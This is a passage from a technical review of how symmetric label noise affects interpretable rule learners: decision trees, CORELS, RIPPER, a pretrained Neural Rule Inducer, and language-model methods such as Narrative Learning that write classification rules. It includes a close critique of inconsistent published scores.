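The checkerboard experiments show the same thing. With 20,000 training examples, trees with very small leaves were still not robust, while a minimum of 50 records per leaf was enough for 30% flips. With a minimum of 250, accuracy fell only from 99.95% to 99.82% at 30% flips and to 98.97% at 40%. Ghosh and colleagues also trained Gini trees on real datasets, with at least 50 records per leaf and clean test labels:

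| Dataset | Records | No flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 683 | 92.4% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 83.7% |
| Splice (DNA) | 3,175 | 91.4% | 89.8% | 85.7% | 73.6% |
| Spam | 4,601 | 89.0% | 87.4% | 84.1% | 79.6% |
| Magic (telescope) | 19,020 | 84.1% | 83.0% | 81.9% | 78.3% |

A linear model did much worse on a problem that should have suited it. In one artificial dataset of 40,000 examples, a straight line separates the classes, and 90% of the examples belong to one class. With 20% of the labels flipped, a linear support vector machine's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 90.0%, the same as always predicting the larger class. The tree stayed above 99.9% even with 40% flipped.

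More training data does not protect a tree from noise if the tree can grow without limit. Cohen (1995), in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*, points out that on noisy data the number of rules in an unpruned tree grows in proportion to the number of examples. The leaves therefore still cover few examples each on average.

The stopping rule also matters because the analysis by Ghosh and colleagues, which leaves out pruning, yields the same tree under label noise only if growth stops at a fixed depth, at a fixed leaf size, or when no split has any gain. Requiring a gain of at least 0.01 would stop growth too early, because at r = 0.3 a real gain of 0.05 shows up as 0.008. A minimum leaf size can hide real differences between small groups. If each leaf needs 50 records, a town with 30 borrowers can't have its own leaf, even if those borrowers really are different.

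The printed tree can also change while its accuracy stays about the same. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) describes Gini-style splits as robust in large datasets, but also describes how fluctuating labels can reorganise the whole tree. If two questions at the top of a tree have nearly equal gains, a few flipped labels can change which one is chosen, and every applicant's explanation then starts with a different question. The theorem also doesn't cover flips chosen by an attacker, so trees need separate certificates for those.

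### What flips do to CORELS's penalty

CORELS, the list learner introduced earlier, limits its rules by charging for them. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, define the score of a list with K rules as

training error + λK,

where a lower score is better. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to remove mistakes on more than 1% of the training data. The algorithm discards every list that begins in a certain way as soon as the mistakes and penalties so far exceed the best score found. It can therefore certify that no better list exists. One of its lists predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. It answers yes for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no for everyone else.

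Angelino and colleagues do not analyse label noise, but the effect of symmetric flips follows from the error formula given earlier, which Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, traces to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988. A list with clean error e has a noisy error of r + (1 − 2r)e, so its score on noisy labels is

r + (1 − 2r)e + λK = r + (1 − 2r) × [e + λK / (1 − 2r)].

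The list that minimises the penalised score on noisy labels also minimises the clean score with a penalty of λ / (1 − 2r). A penalty of 0.01 therefore acts like 0.0167 at r = 0.2 and like 0.025 at r = 0.3. A higher penalty never makes the best list longer. These results come from a derivation for large samples, not from an experiment.

As label noise increases, CORELS loses rules for small groups first. Suppose 15 of the lender's 1,000 borrowers share some unusual condition and all of them default, while the rest of the list would predict repayment. With clean labels, a rule for them removes 15 mistakes, or 1.5% of the data, and CORELS keeps it. At r = 0.2, on average 12 of the 15 still appear as defaults and three appear as repayments. The rule then removes 12 mistakes and adds three, a net improvement of 0.9%, which is less than the penalty for adding a rule. In a group this small, the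 number of flipped labels varies enough by chance that the rule would still survive in about 40% of noisy copies of the file.

On the reoffending data, Angelino and colleagues obtained lists of two or three rules with a penalty of λ = 0.01 and of one rule with λ = 0.02. According to the derivation, flipping a quarter of the labels would have the same effect as doubling the penalty, so a defendant's explanation would shrink to a single condition.

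A user who knows r can undo the shortening by multiplying the penalty by (1 − 2r), which gives 0.006 at r = 0.2. But the original penalty of 0.01 also keeps out false rules. For a group of 20 borrowers who all repaid, CORELS would add a rule predicting default only if at least 16 of their labels flipped, which has a chance of about one in 70 million at r = 0.2. At this penalty, CORELS is far more likely to omit a true rule than to add a false one for a group like this.

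*Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (2025) reports label-noise experiments that contradict the idea that optimal methods are less robust to noise than greedy ones. That idea might seem plausible because an exhaustive search seems more likely to find rules that fit the wrong labels. The optimal trees in these comparisons were limited in size, as CORELS's lists effectively are.

Diochnos also gives a sample size that guarantees a good choice from a finite set of candidates. To get a clean error below ε with probability 1 − δ, a learner that minimises training error needs at most

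2 ln(2H / δ) / [ε²(1 − 2r)²]

examples, where H is the number of candidates and one of them is perfect. With 100 possible conditions there are about 15.6 million lists of up to three rules. For 90% clean accuracy with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 11,300 examples at r = 0.2 and 25,300 at r = 0.3. These are worst-case figures, and real problems usually need fewer, but the factor 1 / (1 − 2r)² is the same as for tree splits.

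### How RIPPER prunes

Cohen designed RIPPER for large noisy datasets. It writes rules for the rarer class one at a time and assigns every case they don't cover to the other class. For each new rule it divides the remaining records at random, two thirds for growing and one third for pruning. It adds conditions until the rule covers no record of the wrong class in the growing set. Then it tries cutting conditions off the end and keeps the version with the highest value of

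(p − n) / (p + n)

on the pruning set, where p and n are the numbers of positive and negative records that the rule covers.

RIPPER's pruning score is twice the share of positives among the records a rule covers, minus one. Symmetric label flips at rate r multiply this score by (1 − 2r) on average, so versions of a rule keep their order in large samples. Noise harms the growing step more. At r = 0.3, a correct rule that covers 20 growing records has less than one chance in 1,000 of covering no flipped labels, so RIPPER almost always adds conditions that the rule doesn't need.

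Pruning should then remove the useless conditions, but the score ignores how many records a rule covers. Suppose the correct version of a rule covers ten pruning records, seven of which kept their labels, so it scores 0.4. A longer version that covers only two of the ten, picked at random, has a 47% chance that both kept their labels. It would then score 1, and pruning would keep the useless conditions.

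As a further defence, RIPPER uses the *description length*, the number of bits needed to write down the rules and the cases they get wrong. It stops adding rules once this length is more than 64 bits above the lowest so far, then deletes any rule whose removal shortens it. An earlier algorithm, IREP, stopped at the first rule with an error rate above 50% on the pruning set. Cohen found that the estimated error rate varied so much for rules covering few records that IREP often stopped too soon.

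Label noise affects a description-length penalty more than it affects CORELS's penalty. In an idealised case with equal classes, recording a label without any rule takes one bit. A correct rule saves that bit when labels are clean, but only 0.28 bits at r = 0.2 and 0.12 bits at r = 0.3, because the encoding must still list the flipped cases. A rule that takes ten bits to encode therefore saves as many bits as it uses after ten clean records, but needs 36 records at r = 0.2 and 84 at r = 0.3. In small noisy samples, RIPPER may delete correct rules along with false ones.

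Cohen's paper does not show how accurate RIPPER remains under label noise. RIPPER's error rate was no higher than that of C4.5rules, a leading competitor, on 22 of 37 benchmark problems. The only experiment with artificially flipped labels, at a rate of 20%, measured running time. RIPPER processed 500,000 examples in about an hour, while C4.5rules, which starts from an unpruned tree, would have taken an estimated 79 years.

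### The Neural Rule Inducer

Phua (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, compared RIPPER and a decision tree with the Neural Rule Inducer, a neural network that takes labelled examples and outputs a rule. Unlike a language model, it processes no text, and renaming a feature does not affect it. It has about 8.9 million parameters, according to its Hugging Face model card, *Neural Rule Inducer (NRI)*. Phua trained it once on millions of artificial tasks, each with 24 to 48 examples, labels generated by a random rule, and 6 to 12 yes/no features that could appear in that rule. Like TabPFN, it needs no further training for a new task, but its output is a rule that people can read, such as "(A and B) or (C and not D)", with at most eight clauses of up to four conditions each.

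A tree learner repeatedly splits the rows. The inducer first summarises each possible condition in 18 numbers computed over all the examples, including how often the condition holds among positive cases, among negative cases and overall, and how it varies with the other conditions. The network then chooses conditions largely from these summaries.

Label flips also distort the summaries. Suppose a condition holds for 90% of positive and 20% of negative cases, and the classes are equal in size. At a flip rate of r = 0.3, the recorded figures become 69% and 41%. The gap is multiplied by 1 − 2r, falling from 70 to 28 percentage points. But each figure still averages over a whole class, whereas a tree's later splits rely on a few records.

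Phua credits this statistical encoding for the inducer's stability under noise, which is plausible but untested. The network also has a second branch that attends to individual examples, because two conditions can have identical rates but cover different positive cases. Phua's ablations removed parts of the training objective but kept both branches. The inducer may also have been trained on some wrong labels, since Phua lists label noise as an optional step in generating the training tasks but gives no rate.

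*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) gives some independent support for the idea that aggregation helps. For document-access decisions, it compares rules mined from groups of records with a classifier trained on the same noisy labels. The researchers expected the rules to improve relative to the classifier as noise rose, until the noise damaged the rules too. They tested noise levels from 0 to 0.25 and found a benefit only within a band of that range.

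In the inducer's own noise test, Phua flipped labels at random and measured accuracy:

| Labels flipped | Inducer | RIPPER | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.3% | 98.4% | 100% |
| 30% | 87.4% | 70.3% | 69.9% |

The pretrained rule inducer starts well behind decision trees and rule lists but overtakes both when about 15% of labels are flipped. At 30%, it leads by 17 points.

Phua does not state how many examples each method received, how RIPPER was configured, or whether the scoring labels were clean, all of which affect this result. The tree used the default settings of scikit-learn, a standard software library, so it was not pruned and its leaves could contain as few as one record. According to the model card, the full evaluation code is private.

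The tree's score of 69.9% at r = 0.3 suggests that the scoring labels were clean, whether it was scored on its training rows or on new cases. A tree that memorises its training labels reproduces every flip, so on its training rows it would match about 70% of the original labels and all of the noisy ones. On new cases it would still match about 70% of clean labels, but only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of noisy ones. The tree's perfect score at zero noise is easiest to explain if Phua scored it on its training rows. In that case, the test measured how well each method recovers the original labels from noisy ones, not how well it predicts new cases.

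Memorisation does not fully explain the results. A tree that memorised its training labels would be 85% accurate with 15% of labels flipped, and if the inducer's accuracy falls linearly with noise, the two would be equally accurate at about 9% noise. Either Phua tested widely spaced noise levels, or the tree did somewhat better at low noise than it would have by memorising.

The tree's collapse is consistent with the theorem of Ghosh and colleagues, which concerns the best split at a node with plenty of records. The default tree keeps splitting long after the last useful split. It stops only when every record in a region has the same label, so if one label is flipped, it keeps splitting until it has isolated that record. The splits near the top may well be correct even when the leaves fit the noise. The breast cancer tree with at least 50 records per leaf lost only about two points at 30%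 flips, against 30 points for Phua's tree. The datasets differ, so the two losses are not directly comparable, but the most likely cause of most of the gap is that Phua's tree had no minimum leaf size. A pruned tree would have been a fairer comparison for Phua's other method, which was limited to eight short clauses.

RIPPER's drop in accuracy is harder to explain, because it does prune. If the noise test used samples as small as the inducer's training tasks, the first pruning set would have held only 8 to 16 records, too few to tell a real condition from one that fits by chance. RIPPER could also have deleted too much and fallen back on its default class. The accuracy figures cannot distinguish these two failures, but the lengths of the rules would. Elsewhere in Phua's paper, RIPPER scored 20.6% on a hepatitis dataset where always predicting the larger class scores 79.4%, so it evidently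 assigned every patient to the smaller class.

The inducer had an advantage under heavy noise but not on ordinary data. On 14 real datasets without added label flips, it averaged 69.7%, compared with 75.5% for RIPPER and 79.8% for the decision tree. All the methods learned from small samples, a fifth of each dataset according to the paper and about 4% according to the model card. In a follow-up, *Pretrain on Small Synthetic Data, Scale Large for Free* (Phua, 2026), the original inducer averaged 70.2% on 19 datasets and a redesigned version averaged 76.2%, while trees trained on each dataset averaged 89.5%. Most of these datasets have more features than the inducer's training data did. On artificial tasks, the original inducer's accuracy on the labels it was given fell from 88% with 12 features to 49% with 1,024.

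The inducer can also predict accurately with a wrong rule. With clean labels and 12 features, it recovered a rule logically equivalent to the true one in 99.5% of tasks when the true rule was a single condition, but in only 24.0% when the true rule had four clauses of three conditions each. Its predictions were still at least 85% accurate. Phua did not report rule recovery with flipped labels, so the 87.4% at 30% noise may include many rules that predict well but are not equivalent to the true rule.

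## Narrative Learning compared with six explainable models on six datasets

The Neural Rule Inducer produces readable rules but works with numbers alone. Narrative Learning uses language models for the whole job, with an overseer that writes the rule in English and an underling that applies it. Baker compared the method with six explainable models and a dummy that always predicts the more common class. Three of the six datasets were synthetic, with 0%, 10% and 20% noise. The comparison is still a weak test of how each method copes with noise, partly because of how the datasets differ and partly because the published scores contradict each other.

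### From a dozen examples to a rule

Narrative Learning handles problems with two classes. It splits the records into training, validation and test sets, then works in rounds:

1. The underling labels each record separately. In the first round its only instruction is to choose randomly.
2. The overseer receives the underling's accuracy, precision, recall and F1, the earlier prompts, and a few training examples of each outcome (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives).
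3. The overseer first explains what should change and then writes a new prompt. Its instructions call for clear thresholds and at least one new rule that would correct a mistake it has just seen.
4. The underling applies the new prompt, and the cycle repeats until the validation score has gone three rounds without improving.

Baker chose a limit of three rounds without improvement because one small model, run for 100 rounds on every dataset, never improved after a longer gap. The overseers were 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the underlings were two cheap OpenAI models. Self-hosted overseers did no better than chance.

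Single narratives varied a lot in quality, so the final classifier takes a majority vote of three. Baker tried every trio, kept the one with the best validation score and measured its accuracy on the test set.

A decision tree computes its splits from all the training records, but the overseer sees only 12 at a time, or 40 in a variant with ten examples of each outcome. Half of these are apparent mistakes. If some training labels are wrong, they will be concentrated among the apparent mistakes, which makes those records a poor basis for a new rule. Suppose the current rule is right about 90% of cases and the flip rate is 0.2. The rule disagrees with the recorded label in 26% of cases: 8% where the rule is wrong and the label is correct, and 18% where the rule is right but the label was flipped. About 69% of the apparent mistakes are therefore correct predictions with bad labels. In a 12-record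 sample, that is about four of the six apparent mistakes on average, and the overseer is instructed to write a rule for at least one of the six.

The problem gets worse as the rule improves, because the only examples a perfect rule appears to get wrong are those with flipped labels. Boosting has a similar weakness, since it also concentrates on the examples it gets wrong. The validation score protects Narrative Learning because it averages over many records. A rule invented to explain one flipped label will seldom raise that score, and the process stops after three rounds without improvement.

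More examples per round might help the overseer tell a pattern from an error. Baker found no difference in accuracy between three and ten examples of each outcome (p = 0.753), but did not report the comparison separately for the noisy datasets, where a difference would be most likely.

### The disguises and one generated rule

Language models already know that women and first-class passengers were more likely to survive the Titanic. An overseer could write a good rule for the passenger list without learning anything from the examples, so Baker disguised each of the three real datasets:

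- The 891 Titanic passengers became patients in a medical trial. Age was tripled and renamed as months of treatment, fares were multiplied by 1,000, and the three ports became Melbourne, Delhi and Lisbon.
- The 569 tumours in the Wisconsin breast cancer data became exoplanets, with two invented species in place of "malignant" and "benign". Some measurements were replaced by logarithms, square roots or ranks.
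- The 1,000 borrowers in the South German Credit data became coral reefs.

The disguise makes the comparison fairer to the classical models, which can't use outside knowledge about shipwrecks. It also removes an advantage that a language model would have in practice. The experiments with CLIPPER measure that advantage directly. The synthetic datasets needed no disguise because nobody had published them.

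OpenAI's o1 model, shown ten examples of each outcome, wrote a decision list for the disguised Titanic data. Translated back, it reads roughly as follows:

1. If the passenger had four or more siblings or spouses aboard, predict death.
2. If the passenger was male, boarded at Southampton and was at least 3.33 years old, predict death.
3. If the passenger was female, boarded at Queenstown and paid less than 7.7, predict death.
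4. Otherwise, predict survival.

The age limit of 3.33 years comes from the disguise, where it corresponds to ten "months of treatment". The list is easy to follow, and it ignores passenger class. It also predicts survival for almost every man who boarded at Cherbourg, a rule that someone who knew the history would be unlikely to write.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, shown three examples of each outcome, wrote an equally clear rule for the same data. Its rule uses class, fare, age and relatives aboard, but not sex. The two rules disagree about a 30-year-old woman who travelled alone in third class from Southampton and paid a fare of 8. The o1 list reaches its default and predicts survival, while the Haiku rule predicts death because the fare is too low. A vote among three such narratives may be more accurate than any one of them, but it is harder to explain. For example, a loan applicant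 might be refused by two narratives for different reasons and approved by the third.

### Scores on the real datasets

Baker scores each method with a formula named after Krichevsky and Trofimov:

S = −log((c + ½) / (n + 1)),

where c is the number of correct predictions and n the number of cases. Lower is better. The added ½ and 1 reward a perfect result on a large test set more than one on a small test set. With base-10 logarithms, 40 correct out of 40 scores 0.005 and 200 out of 200 scores 0.001.

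A second table in the paper converts the scores to accuracies. These are the figures for the real datasets, in per cent:

| Method | Titanic | Breast cancer | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 72.9 | 83.2 | 64.3 |
| Decision tree | 68.2 | 85.2 | 51.4 |
| RuleFit | 74.1 | 81.3 | 71.0 |
| Bayesian rule list | 33.0 | 72.1 | 14.9 |
| CORELS | 70.5 | 63.6 | 69.1 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 76.5 | 85.2 | 68.1 |
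| Dummy | 46.3 | 38.9 | 69.1 |
| Narrative Learning | 78.4 | 89.4 | 68.1 |

A Bayesian rule list is a decision list chosen by weighing fit to the data against a prior preference for short lists. An explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each feature and adds the curves' values, so a user can plot what each feature contributes.

Narrative Learning came first on the Titanic and breast cancer data, by 1.9 and 4.2 points. It also came first on the three synthetic datasets, which gives Baker's headline result of five wins out of six. On the credit data it did worse than both RuleFit and the dummy.

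Much of the paper concerns progress over time, and Baker attributes the wins to newer language models. Baker writes that the Titanic trend remains significant after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter to allow for several comparisons, and that the breast cancer trend does not. This is an error, because the breast cancer trend has the smaller p-value (0.0036 against 0.0051) and must remain significant under any correction that leaves the Titanic trend significant.

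### The three noise levels

Each synthetic dataset has 200 records, two normally distributed features and a straight boundary between the classes. The published accuracies, again in per cent, are:

| Method | Espionage (0% noise) | Time travel insurance (10%) | Magic potions (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 68.3 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| Decision tree | 68.3 | 45.7 | 68.3 |
| RuleFit | 62.1 | 50.9 | 62.1 |
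| Bayesian rule list | 83.2 | 40.8 | 31.5 |
| CORELS | 68.3 | 62.1 | 31.5 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 68.3 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| Dummy | 31.5 | 23.1 | 31.5 |
| Narrative Learning | 85.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Lead over the best rival | 1.8 | 17.9 | 6.7 |

Narrative Learning's accuracy falls by five points with each step up in noise, but its lead over the best rival is smallest with no noise, largest at 10% and in between at 20%. Baker concludes that the method usually predicts better than its rivals, "particularly on datasets with low amounts of noise". This matches the method's accuracy but not its lead, which is the relevant measure for choosing between methods.

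The columns also differ in more than noise. The espionage features have averages of 70 and 30, with standard deviations of 10 and 8. The averages are 12 and 5 for time travel insurance and 40 and 15 for magic potions, with different spreads. The boundaries may lie in different places relative to the data. The decision tree and RuleFit score exactly the same at 20% noise as at 0%, and much worse at 10%. If noise were the main influence, their scores at 10% should fall between the other two. Something else about the time travel data evidently makes them hard for these methods, and the big lead there may have little to do with noise.

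The best competing model also changes each time, from the Bayesian rule list to CORELS to the decision tree. On the potions data, CORELS and the Bayesian rule list only match the dummy model. CORELS probably fell back on its default rule, which is likely in small, noisy samples because it penalizes longer rule lists.

The leads are small compared with the likely sampling error. Baker does not state the size of the test sets. If a fifth of the records were held out, each test set would have 40 cases, and one case would change accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. The espionage lead would then be less than one case and the potions lead about three. Even the lead of 17.9 points would be about seven cases, or roughly 1.8 standard errors if the two accuracies varied independently.

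How the ensembles were selected adds to the doubt. One narrative from each of 14 overseers gives 364 possible trios, and two from each gives 3,276. Picking the best trio on a small validation set favours those that scored well by luck. That luck does not carry over to a separate test set, so the chosen trio's test score would still be fair. But the score in the table belongs to the "most recent successful" ensemble, in a series where each new entry was the best so far. If Baker counted an ensemble as successful because of its test score, the published figure is biased upwards. The classical models have one published score each.

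### Where the noise went

Baker gives a noise percentage for each synthetic dataset but doesn't explain what was altered. The percentage might be the share of flipped labels or refer to random changes to the features. Baker also doesn't specify whether the noise also affected the test records.

The table doesn't show whether noise hurt Narrative Learning, because that depends on whether the test labels were noisy too. If the noise was symmetric label flips and the test labels were clean, the method's accuracy fell from 85% to 75% as noise rose. If the test labels were also flipped, the error formula from earlier converts the published 80% at 10% noise and 75% at 20% noise into clean accuracies of 87.5% and 91.7%, which would mean the method became more accurate as noise increased. Its leads at those two noise levels would also grow, to 22.4 and 11.2 points, and the lead at 10% noise would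 still be the larger one.

Baker writes that the method reached 100% validation and test accuracy on the potions data. If each of 40 test labels had a 20% chance of being flipped, a perfect rule would match all of them about once in 7,500 attempts. A perfect score therefore suggests that the test labels were clean, that the noise was in the features, or that the test set was tiny. The reported 100% also contradicts the table, where the potions ensemble has 75%.

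### Scores that cannot all be right

Changing the base of the logarithm does not resolve the contradiction over the potions data. The ensemble's score there is S = 0.126. A perfect classifier would get that score on a test set of about one case with base 10, about three with natural logarithms and five with base 2. None of these is a believable test set size for a dataset of 200 records. The text and the table may refer to different ensembles, but then the table does not contain the best result, although it is captioned as showing the best-performing ensemble.

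The paper doesn't name the base, but assuming base 10 and setting n to the size of the whole dataset reproduces the accuracy table to the last digit. The synthetic sets have 200 records each, and the ensemble scores correspond to exactly 170, 160 and 150 correct predictions. A held-out test set must be smaller than the whole dataset, so either the conversion used the wrong n or the ensembles were scored on every record, including the ones they learned from.

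The classical models' scores don't fit the same assumptions. The decision tree scores 0.166 on the potions data. With 200 records and base-10 logarithms, 136 correct predictions give 0.168 and 137 give 0.165, so no whole number of correct predictions gives the published score. For the classical models, Baker may have used a different number of test records, averaged several runs, or used another logarithm base.

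If the classical scores are natural logarithms and the ensemble scores are base 10, Narrative Learning would lose on all three synthetic datasets. The decision tree would have an accuracy of 84.7% on the potions data to the ensemble's 75%, the Bayesian rule list would lead by 92.2% to 85.0% on the espionage data, and CORELS would lead by 81.3% to 80.0% on time travel insurance. There is no direct evidence that the bases were mixed, but nothing in the paper rules it out. If both sets of scores share a base, Narrative Learning wins on all three datasets whichever base it is, and its largest lead is still at 10% noise.

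The dummy's accuracies are odd too. A classifier that always predicts the more common class should get at least half of a two-class test set right, unless the class that was more common in training is rarer in the test set. That can happen by chance in a small sample, but the table puts the dummy below 50% on five of the six datasets. About 62% of the passengers in the Titanic file died and 63% of the Wisconsin tumours were benign, so the dummy should score close to those figures, but it gets 46.3% on Titanic and 38.9% on Wisconsin. On the credit data, where 70% of borrowers were good risks, its 69.1% is about right. If the logarithms were natural, the accuracies would be 71.5% on Titanic, 66.4% on Wisconsin and 85.1% on credit. The Wisconsin figure would then be about right, but the Titanic and credit figures would be too high.

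Logistic regression's result on the espionage data is the hardest to believe. The data have two features, no noise and a straight boundary, the kind of problem logistic regression solves best. With well over 100 training records, it should get nearly everything right. The table gives it 68.3%, and only 89% even if the score is read in base 2. Perhaps the classical models received the data in an unsuitable form, or the boundary is less simple than described. In either case, a win over logistic regression on this dataset is poor evidence that Narrative Learning is the better method.

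The Bayesian rule list's 14.9% accuracy on the credit data raises a similar suspicion. Reversing all its predictions would give 85.1% accuracy, 14 points above the best method in the table. Either a swapped label in the scoring or a base other than 10 would explain this.

Baker had posted no corrected version by January 2026, and there is no known replication. The paper contains no adversarial experiment, and Baker leaves to future work both robustness and the question of which dataset properties help or hurt the method. A proper noise test would flip training labels in one dataset at several rates, keep the test labels clean and use the same corrupted copies for every method. The test need not cost much, because Baker ran most of the original experiments on free allocations from the model providers.

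### Running the same rule twice

Such an experiment would also need repeated runs because, as Baker acknowledges, a language model applying an English rule may give different answers for the same record.

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one. The *temperature* setting controls how random the pick is. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at temperature zero the model should always pick the most probable token, so in theory its answers never change. The study found low consistency when small models answered the same multiple-choice questions repeatedly.

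Hosted models are not fully repeatable even at a temperature of zero, because the way a provider groups requests from different users can slightly alter the calculations. *GYROval* (2026) describes a test in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large open-weight model and got 80 different completions. After the company changed the software so that grouping no longer affected the calculations, all 1,000 completions were identical.

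The effect on a classifier depends on how sure the model is. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities and found that those between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied. Short answers also varied less, because they leave fewer places for runs to differ. An underling that applies the o1 list to a man of 40 from Southampton and answers with a single digit should therefore be very stable. Letting it write out its reasoning first, as Narrative Learning allows, adds many tokens. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that accuracy can vary by a few points between repeated runs at fixed settings, most of all in reasoning models, where an early difference affects everything that follows.

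Vague rules are a greater risk than hardware. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was given ten examples of each outcome instead of three, it wrote a long scoring system for the Titanic data that gives fares 40% of the weight and uses an "adaptive sigmoid function with enhanced sensitivity", which it never defines. GPT-4o wrote a narrative with instructions to be cautious about age and to balance the factors. Any person or model applying such instructions has to invent the missing parts, and two readers will invent different ones. Baker reports that early open-source underlings sometimes misread narratives and stronger models did not, but some narratives were still incomplete or impossible to apply.

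These narratives also fail Baker's own test of concordance. The paper's readability check would not catch them, because it measures how quickly new words appear as a text grows longer, and a narrative can repeat a small vocabulary and still leave out the formula it depends on. The check found no significant rise in this rate over time.

Temperature zero can hide this vagueness. If the instructions make "repaid" only slightly more probable than "defaulted" for an applicant, a model at a higher temperature will switch between the two, and anyone who runs it several times will notice. At temperature zero it will usually repeat the same answer, even though the instructions support that answer no more strongly. *GYROval* cites Miller's related warning that lowering the temperature can bias an evaluation or make its result less precise.

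Run-to-run variation can be small. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5, whose temperature users cannot set, wrote test cases for the same 43 software requirements three times. The success rate was close to 96% in every run, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements.

In a noise experiment, a few points of variation would obscure the espionage lead of 1.8 points and perhaps the potions lead of 6.7. Training also varies, because the same overseer may write a different narrative from the same examples, and Baker does not establish by how much. Retraining on unchanged labels would provide the necessary baseline. Applying each finished rule several times, with more than one underling, would then distinguish bad rules from badly applied ones. If an underling departs from a rule at random on 5% of records, even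 a perfect rule scores only 95%, however clean the training labels are.

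## Controlled tests of language models that write rules from wrong examples

Baker's comparison changed both the dataset and the noise level. In a controlled test, the experimenters write a rule themselves, corrupt only the training examples and score the result on clean ones. Several research groups have run such tests on language models. Most of the models are now old, but the tests still show how an error in an example ends up in a rule.

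### One wrong example in eight

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, gave GPT-4 eight examples of a hidden operation on lists of numbers, such as "keep only the first item". They used a procedure called Iterative Hypothesis Refinement:

1. The model proposes five rules in English and translates each into a Python function.
2. The computer runs every function on the eight examples and keeps the one that gets the most right.
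3. If that function gets all eight right, the process stops. Otherwise the model sees the examples it got wrong and proposes five new rules, for up to three rounds.

With clean examples, the final rules gave the correct output for 71.2% of new lists. When the researchers changed one or two numbers in the output of one of the eight examples, accuracy fell by about 20 points, to 50.9%. They show this result in a chart; the 50.9% figure is cited in *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (Yang, Wu and Yue, 2026). These percentages are for individual outputs. Even with clean examples, the rule was right on every new list in only 61.2% of tasks.

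Two or four wrong examples did more harm, and warning the model that some might be wrong only partly helped. With so few examples, a wrong one can leave the hidden rule ambiguous, so Qiu and colleagues gave people the same tasks. People also did worse with a wrong example, but their relative drop was smaller than the model's.

The procedure probably contributes to the problem. With one wrong example, the true rule fits only seven of the eight, so the procedure never stops early when it finds that rule. A rule with an exception for the wrong example fits all eight and replaces it. GPT-4 tended to write such exceptions even when all the examples were correct. In one case it began with "remove the value 2" and then changed the rule to remove 6 if the list contains a 6, and otherwise remove 2. Narrative Learning's loop has the same weakness.

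### Shoes and Zendo

Yang and colleagues flipped training labels in two artificial tasks and kept the test labels clean. In the first, Shoes, each sentence describes a shoe's colour, material, style, price and comfort, and the label is whether the shoe suits a business occasion. In the main experiment, expensive, black, formal leather shoes qualify, as do very comfortable casual shoes in synthetic leather. The second task, Zendo, is adapted from psychology experiments and describes scenes with several coloured pieces. A scene qualifies if it contains a red, a green and a blue piece, or if a piece with a particular orientation shares a coordinate with a green one. Zendo is harder because its rules concern relations between objects.

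The experiment compared three ways of using a language model:

- HypoGeniC keeps a bank of hypotheses in ordinary language, scores them by how well they predict, and writes new ones when the existing ones fail. A language model applies the hypotheses to new cases.
- Iterative Hypothesis Refinement produces a Python function, as above.
- In the researchers' own method, a language model chooses a vocabulary (such as "leather" or "contact") and translates each description into logical facts. A conventional solver, MAXSYNTH, then searches for the rules.

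Each dataset had 100 examples, half of them positive, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Language model | Shoes: HypoGeniC | Shoes: code | Shoes: solver | Zendo: HypoGeniC | Zendo: code | Zendo: solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.7 | 96.7 | 87.9 | 73.3 | 50.0 | 76.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.0 | 98.3 | 88.3 | 68.3 | 60.0 | 81.3 |
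| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0 | 95.0 | 88.3 | 70.0 | 46.7 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.3 | failed | 87.9 | 46.7 | failed | 80.0 |

On Shoes, code written by a language model was nearly perfect despite the wrong labels, and it beat the solver by 7 to 10 points. On Zendo it was close to chance, with an F1, averaged over the two classes, of 34.1% using GPT-4o. A function that gives every scene the same answer would get 33.3% on balanced data, so the written functions probably gave nearly every scene the same answer. The code method also received the Zendo scenes as structured data, while the other two methods received sentences.

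The solver was the most consistent of the three and had the best average over the two tasks. HypoGeniC's scores are harder to interpret because a language model applies its rules and may misapply them. Qiu and colleagues found that, on one set of tasks, GPT-4 solved more than 80% when a program applied its rules and almost none when it applied them itself.

Each test set held only 20 cases, and the results average three generated datasets, so one case changes a score by 1.7 percentage points, and a score of 80% has a standard error of about 5 points. With GPT-4o on Zendo, the solver's lead over HypoGeniC is two cases. The solver's scores of 87.9% and 81.3% do not match any whole number of correct answers out of 60, so its test sets may have differed in size, perhaps because some descriptions failed to translate.

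Yang and colleagues also varied the flip rate. Their introduction lists rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, but their description of the experiment lists 0%, 10% and 20%. In their chart of F1 scores, the code method and the solver both got worse as noise rose, while HypoGeniC stayed roughly level but scored below both, even at high noise. The code method's lead can only hold for Shoes or for an average over both tasks, because at 10% noise the method already trailed HypoGeniC on Zendo with every model that could run it.

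The code method and the solver must have found worse rules, because the test labels were clean and the correct rules would score 100% on them at any noise level. The researchers consider the decline natural because even the correct rules cannot reproduce flipped labels, but that explains only a worse fit to the training data.

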